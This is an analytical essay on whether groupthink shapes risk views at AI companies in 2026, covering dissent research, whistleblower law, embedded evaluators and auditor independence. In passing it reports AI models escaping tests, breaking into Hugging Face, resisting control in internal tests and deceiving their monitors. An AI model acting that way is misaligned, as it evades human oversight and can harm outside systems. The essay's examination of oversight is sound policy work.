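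Janis also describes how Johnson's circle "domesticated" its doubters, who could object as long as they didn't take their doubts to outsiders or challenge the group's basic assumptions. Hubinger did take his doubts to outsiders when he posted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. It is less clear whether Anthropic's leaders tolerate a challenge to their basic assumptions. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) writes that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", then published a plan to keep building.

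According to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), Coxon and Amodei disagreed about whether the United States and China could ever negotiate an alternative to their race toward self-improving AI. Coxon thought Anthropic had largely started that race and had justified it with "a belief in its inevitability". If there is groupthink at Anthropic, it is more likely to be in this assumption than in the company's estimate of the danger. But Amodei had also proposed placing independent watchdogs inside the AI companies, so he hadn't simply dismissed the criticism.

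### Three rival explanations

Shared evidence and selection can also make colleagues agree. A third possibility is indifference: most employees may not think about the question much, and outsiders may mistake a vocal minority for the whole company. Each explanation leads to different expectations:

| Explanation | Differences between companies | When views change | Senior staff | People who leave |
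|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groupthink | Follow how insulated each leadership is and what its leader prefers | When the leader or close colleagues shift | Stay near the leader's view | Drift toward outsiders' views |
| Shared evidence | Small if their models are similar | Soon after new results, at several companies | Change early, because they see more | Keep their views until new evidence appears |
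| Selection | Exist from the day people join | Slowly, as people come and go | Resemble the early recruits | Held similar views before they joined |
| Indifference | Small across the whole workforce | Rarely | Have stronger opinions than most staff | Mostly say nothing |

Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely as OpenAI's to sign the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, even though the companies have models of similar strength and both had models escape from tests. Selection seems to explain most of the difference, since Anthropic began with people from the AI safety community and kept attracting recruits who were already worried, such as Coxon. Its leaders' public support for the letter may also explain some of it. More than 90% of staff at each company didn't sign, which is consistent with the indifference Leo Gao described.

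Selection can't easily explain how quickly worry spread in 2026. Suppose 20% of a company's 5,000 employees are worried. If nobody changed their mind or left, the company would have to hire about 1,670 people, all of them worried, to raise that share to 40%. Some people also said they had changed their minds. A few hours before Coxon announced his resignation, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, posted that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, as Slashdot noted.

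Clark worked at a different company and posted first, so he wasn't copying Coxon. Pachocki's essay, published two days earlier, could still have influenced him. The simpler explanation is that Clark and Coxon were responding to evidence, since OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that summer. Mills later reported that breakthroughs inside both companies had shocked researchers, and that their newest models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests.

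The motives of the many people who spoke up after Coxon are harder to interpret. Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, reported researchers' fears in the same week that the resignation and the break-in were drawing public attention. Some of Coxon's supporters may have been reacting to the break-in, and others may have held the same opinion for years and finally felt able to say it.

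The evidence on senior staff is mixed. Marks said that senior people at Anthropic are more worried, which shared evidence and selection would explain equally well. Groupthink could even explain it, if the leader is worried and the people around him have adopted his view. But employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with the danger, which seems to suggest that senior people are less worried.

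Some prominent people have kept their views after leaving the companies. Ten weeks after he resigned, Coxon spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters. Nolan reported that more than 100 people there demanded a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI. Coxon had spent most of his career at OpenAI, where he said many colleagues didn't share his fear, so he probably hadn't got it from them. But ten weeks is a short time, and people who resign in protest are the least likely to change their minds.

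People who leave a company may also stay in its social world. A researcher who had recently left a leading AI company told CNN, in an interview that Slashdot quoted, that people often discussed the danger of AI at Silicon Valley parties and that most people there would say AI had some chance of killing everyone. If colleagues, former colleagues and friends at rival labs all share an opinion, a person can change jobs several times without meeting anyone who rejects it. A better test would compare these leavers with people who moved to another city and line of work, but nobody appears to have tried it.

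### Conforming around alarm

A group can agree too readily that something is dangerous, as well as that it is safe. People who call the labs victims of groupthink often mean that staff have talked themselves into feeling safe. Janis's cases encourage this reading, because feeling invulnerable is the first symptom on his list. Esser explains that the political scientist Paul 't Hart distinguished groups that cling together because they fear failure from groups that do so because they expect a triumph. An AI company could cling together for both reasons, since many of its staff fear that AI will kill them and also expect it to cure diseases.

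On a team that values worry, an engineer who finds a harmless explanation for an alarming test result may have to defend it for an hour, while a colleague with a frightening explanation is readily believed. A team that values calm will question the frightening explanation harder. Both teams will feel that they have examined the evidence carefully, and group polarization can then push their views further apart.

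Anthropic is the more likely of the two companies to have a culture of conformity around alarm about AI, given where its early staff came from. Most of the Anthropic employees who made news by criticizing the company in 2026 thought it wasn't cautious enough. That could be because calm employees keep quiet, because few employees are calm, or because a researcher who thinks AI is probably fine gets less news coverage. Worried people can also be too confident. Answering questions online, Coxon said that by going slower "we can take risk to 0%", a certainty that few engineers would claim about a bridge. A friend who shared his fear would have little social reason to ask him for evidence.

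Close agreement among colleagues does not show that their risk estimates are accurate. Suppose three people at one lab put the risk of catastrophe at 19%, 20% and 21%, and three at another put it at 1%, 2% and 3%. If the best estimate from all the available evidence were 11%, both groups' averages would be off by nine points, in opposite directions. Three people who said 1%, 11% and 21% would disagree far more, but their average would be exactly right.

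A group's level of agreement therefore can't show whether its estimate is too high or too low, but checking its predictions about nearer events sometimes can. Before 100 safety tests, an alarmed team might expect the model to cheat in 30 and a calm team might expect 5. If it cheats in 12, the first team was too pessimistic about cheating and the second too optimistic. The result wouldn't settle how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but each team would know which of its assumptions to check first.

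## What has been tried to protect disagreement

A team can check its forecasts against test results only if someone was willing to state a different forecast beforehand. Psychologists have tested several ways to encourage such disagreement in meetings. AI companies have set up channels for raising concerns, and lawmakers have begun to protect people who use them. There is little public evidence on how well these newer measures work.

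### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

Janis advised groups to appoint a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the favored plan whatever her own view. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each learned that two others also favored a low award. A fourth person either agreed with them, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Nemeth had scripted the messages, so the sincere opponent and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

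Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their own side, while those who had faced a sincere opponent thought more broadly. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then measured the number and quality of the solutions that groups produced. Groups with a sincere dissenter again did better, even compared with groups whose devil's advocate really held the view they had to argue. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending.

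Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found something similar when they studied employees and managers instead of students. They put 201 of them into groups of three and measured how much each group favored looking for information that supported the option it already preferred. Including someone who really preferred another option reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did. In a later experiment, 135 groups chose among four job candidates, and no member had enough information to identify the best one alone. Groups that began by agreeing on the wrong candidate almost never found the right one, while groups that began divided did better, even when every member's first choice was wrong.

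Having a devil's advocate may still be better than having none. In a 1986 experiment with business students, David Schweiger and colleagues found that groups with one made better recommendations than groups that simply sought consensus, though the consensus groups enjoyed working together more. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared devil's advocacy with a structured debate between two opposing plans in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*. Across 25 groups, those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to plan.

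A lab that wants someone to argue against a release could ask an employee who really opposes it. But if everyone in the room assumes that somebody will build superintelligence soon, nobody there can sincerely argue otherwise, and the lab would have to invite an outsider and show her confidential results.

### Estimates, speaking order and surveys

People can also record their opinions before hearing anyone else's. Students in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment conformed much less after signing their own answers. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 Swiss students factual questions and let some of them see one another's guesses between rounds. Their guesses moved closer together without becoming more accurate overall, and they became more confident.

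A formula for the error of a group's average shows why independence matters. If n people's errors each have a standard deviation of s, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, then

standard deviation of the average = s × √[(1 + (n − 1)r) / n]

Suppose ten colleagues each estimate a risk with a typical error of 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the error of their average is about 3.2 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, because they have read the same memos and defer to the same people, the error of the average is 7.4 points. Asking 100 such colleagues would reduce that error only to 7.1 points. Writing estimates down before a meeting stops the meeting from raising the correlation, but it can't remove the correlation that already exists.

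The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, keeps people's judgments partly independent while letting them exchange reasons. Participants submit estimates anonymously, a coordinator circulates a summary, and they revise. In a 1999 review of the experiments, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied with them in two. Those studies used questions whose answers researchers could check, so they don't show that the method would make a team's p(doom) estimates more accurate.

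Leaders can make it easier for others to give honest estimates by speaking last. Groups whose leaders push a solution tend to discuss fewer facts, but the experiments that found this mainly compared leaders who promoted a plan with leaders who didn't, so they are only indirect evidence about speaking order. Speaking last also matters less when the leader's opinion is already public. If Amodei spoke last in a meeting about pausing, his staff would still know his views from his essays.

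An anonymous survey can help people who privately disagree but think they are alone. In a 2020 study, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues privately asked young married men in Saudi Arabia whether women should be able to work outside the home. Most said yes but underestimated how many others would. The researchers then told half the men the true figure. Of these men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest.

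An AI company that surveyed its staff for pluralistic ignorance about risk could publish the results in the same way. If the staff do agree, the survey would only confirm it. Anonymity is hard to guarantee on a team of six, and OpenAI staff who know that their employer has used software to trace leaks may not trust a promise of anonymity.

### The companies' own channels

Employees who find a specific problem need a way to report it. After the 2024 dispute over its exit agreements, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which offers an anonymous hotline and bans retaliation. Anthropic has promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to let staff anonymously report possible breaches of that policy to the executive in charge of it, or to the board if the complaint is about that executive.

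Anthropic's reporting channel is useful only for conduct that the policy forbids. Until February 2026, an employee could have reported the company for failing to pause when its own rules required it. Anthropic then dropped the commitment to pause, so an employee who thinks it should pause may have no breach to report, only a disagreement with management.

Google's and Meta's public codes of conduct ban retaliation, but they cover all kinds of misconduct and give little guidance on what to do about a worrying safety test. xAI wrote in its August 2025 risk framework that its staff have whistleblower protections when they report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. When AIWI launched its "Publish Your Policies" campaign in July 2025, OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its full internal whistleblowing policy.

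The campaign asked companies to publish their policies and then data on how well they work. When the campaign began, no major AI company had released such data. AIWI had interviewed insiders who didn't know how their employer's system worked and felt uncomfortable asking. One expected that using it would lead to subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal. A published policy would have explained how the system worked but done little to address the worry about consequences.

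Internal channels matter because people usually try them first. Three-quarters of award recipients in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program had first raised the problem at work. But the number of reports is hard to interpret. Edmondson, for example, found that better-led hospital units recorded more errors. A company would reveal more by publishing how many reports led to a change, how long that took, and whether the people who made them still worked there a year later.

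### Legal protection

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some employees a legal right to raise concerns and requires the largest developers to maintain an anonymous channel for doing so. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly summaries of reports and responses to its board. That could help staff who keep quiet because they expect nobody to listen. The board doesn't have to act on the summaries, but executives can't easily keep it uninformed. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that employers must notify staff of their rights in writing every year and have them acknowledge the notice.

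Any employee can report a violation of the law, including a misleading statement by the company about catastrophic risk. Only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents can claim protection for reporting a danger when no law has been broken. LawAI expects this group to include most people whose work relates to safety, but courts may have to decide. A pretraining researcher with Jacob Coxon's job might not qualify.

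Congress is considering broader protection in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act:

| | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report a danger that breaks no law | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents | AI employees, and also contractors in the version offered for the defense bill |
| How serious the danger must be | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | A "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security |
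| Status | In force | Proposed |

LawAI points out that under SB 53, a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough to protect an employee who reports it. Yet an employee who has seen a model deceive its monitors can seldom estimate how many people it might kill. Staff can also use the anonymous channel in good faith, but they can sue over retaliation only if they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported. Someone with a sincere hunch could therefore follow the procedure, lose her anonymity and have no claim under this part of the law.

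Even when an employee has good evidence of danger, retaliation is hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites the case of a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. California law helps employees in such disputes. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

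The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, less than 1% of the average OpenAI employee's stock-based pay. A lawsuit could cost the company far more, but winning one doesn't restore an employee's career, as AIWI's account of the Tesla whistleblower Lukasz Krupski shows.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with bipartisan sponsors. In June 2026, he and Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, reported in mid-October that the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, but the Senate's version had only cleared committee. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, supported the original bill but warned that it might not cover evaluators hired to test models or employees who report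 violations of state AI law.

Neither measure would clearly have protected the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, if they were dismissed for talking to outside safety groups. Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote in an X post, which Nolan quoted, that California law protects disclosures inside the company or to the government, and that it probably shouldn't cover disclosures to private groups. A researcher who could legally send confidential designs to any nonprofit she trusted might send them to one with poor security. In their letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni themselves made a narrower request. They urged OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organizations, which a company can do without a new law.

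Legal protection reduces the penalty for speaking up, but it does not help when employees have no objection to raise because they share a mistaken belief.

### Letting evaluators in

Outsiders may notice assumptions that employees have stopped questioning, if the company gives them access. On September 12, 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Two months later, the company announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of the promise.

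Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff spend six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December, examining the company's alignment tests and a handful of models. It describes their access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can also ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company. But Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, will disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

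Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a longer stay, with six people at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable.

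Evaluators must also involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees it hasn't approved in advance. Suppose ten researchers in a department of 100 have a serious doubt about a test. An evaluator who interviewed ten people from the department at random would have a 67% chance of meeting at least one of the doubters. If the company chose the interviewees, she might meet none, even if it chose them only for their expertise.

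Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Most of the company's communication happens there, so evaluators can examine a test result without learning whether anyone objected to how managers interpreted it. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

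The companies have good reasons for some limits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious people or reveal commercially sensitive details of the company's computing and training. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). Allowing this time is ordinary practice in computer security, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers.

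Investigators also need employees to talk candidly after an accident. An engineer who expects her first guess at the cause to appear in a public report will probably say less, so it can make sense to confirm informal remarks before publishing them. American aviation has instead let pilots report mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976. NASA removes identifying details and cannot punish the pilots. OpenAI confirms the remarks itself, though its own conduct is in question and it employs the people who made them.

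Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* and said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster, so readers couldn't check much of METR's reasoning.

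### Who chooses the auditor

The next step is to make outside checks routine. On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that minimum internal standards are due by January 31 and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) noted that the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

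None of these deadlines concerns how a company treats staff who disagree. A new safety team may also have little influence, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did after losing its most powerful supporter.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a federal bill requiring outside audits had cleared committee but not reached the House floor by mid-September.

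An auditor who depends on the company she audits for her next contract has a reason to be lenient. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how much this matters at polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that pollution was within the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

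The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the factories. Pollution is also easier to measure than the chance that a future model will escape control. But the result suggests that anyone setting up AI audits should consider who hires, pays and can dismiss the auditor.

Anthropic bars its evaluators from owning its stock, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. Other ties are harder to exclude. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, is also its commercial partner. Mowshowitz repeated a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. He also thought Goodfire's pilot looked much like contract work.

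Even an auditor with no financial ties can share the company's assumptions. Balesni helped found Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI, and Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of safety frameworks before he joined Anthropic. People who move between these organizations know the technology well, and many of them expect superintelligence soon. An audit team could include someone qualified who doubts superintelligence is near, but such a person may be hard to find among people who chose careers evaluating frontier models.
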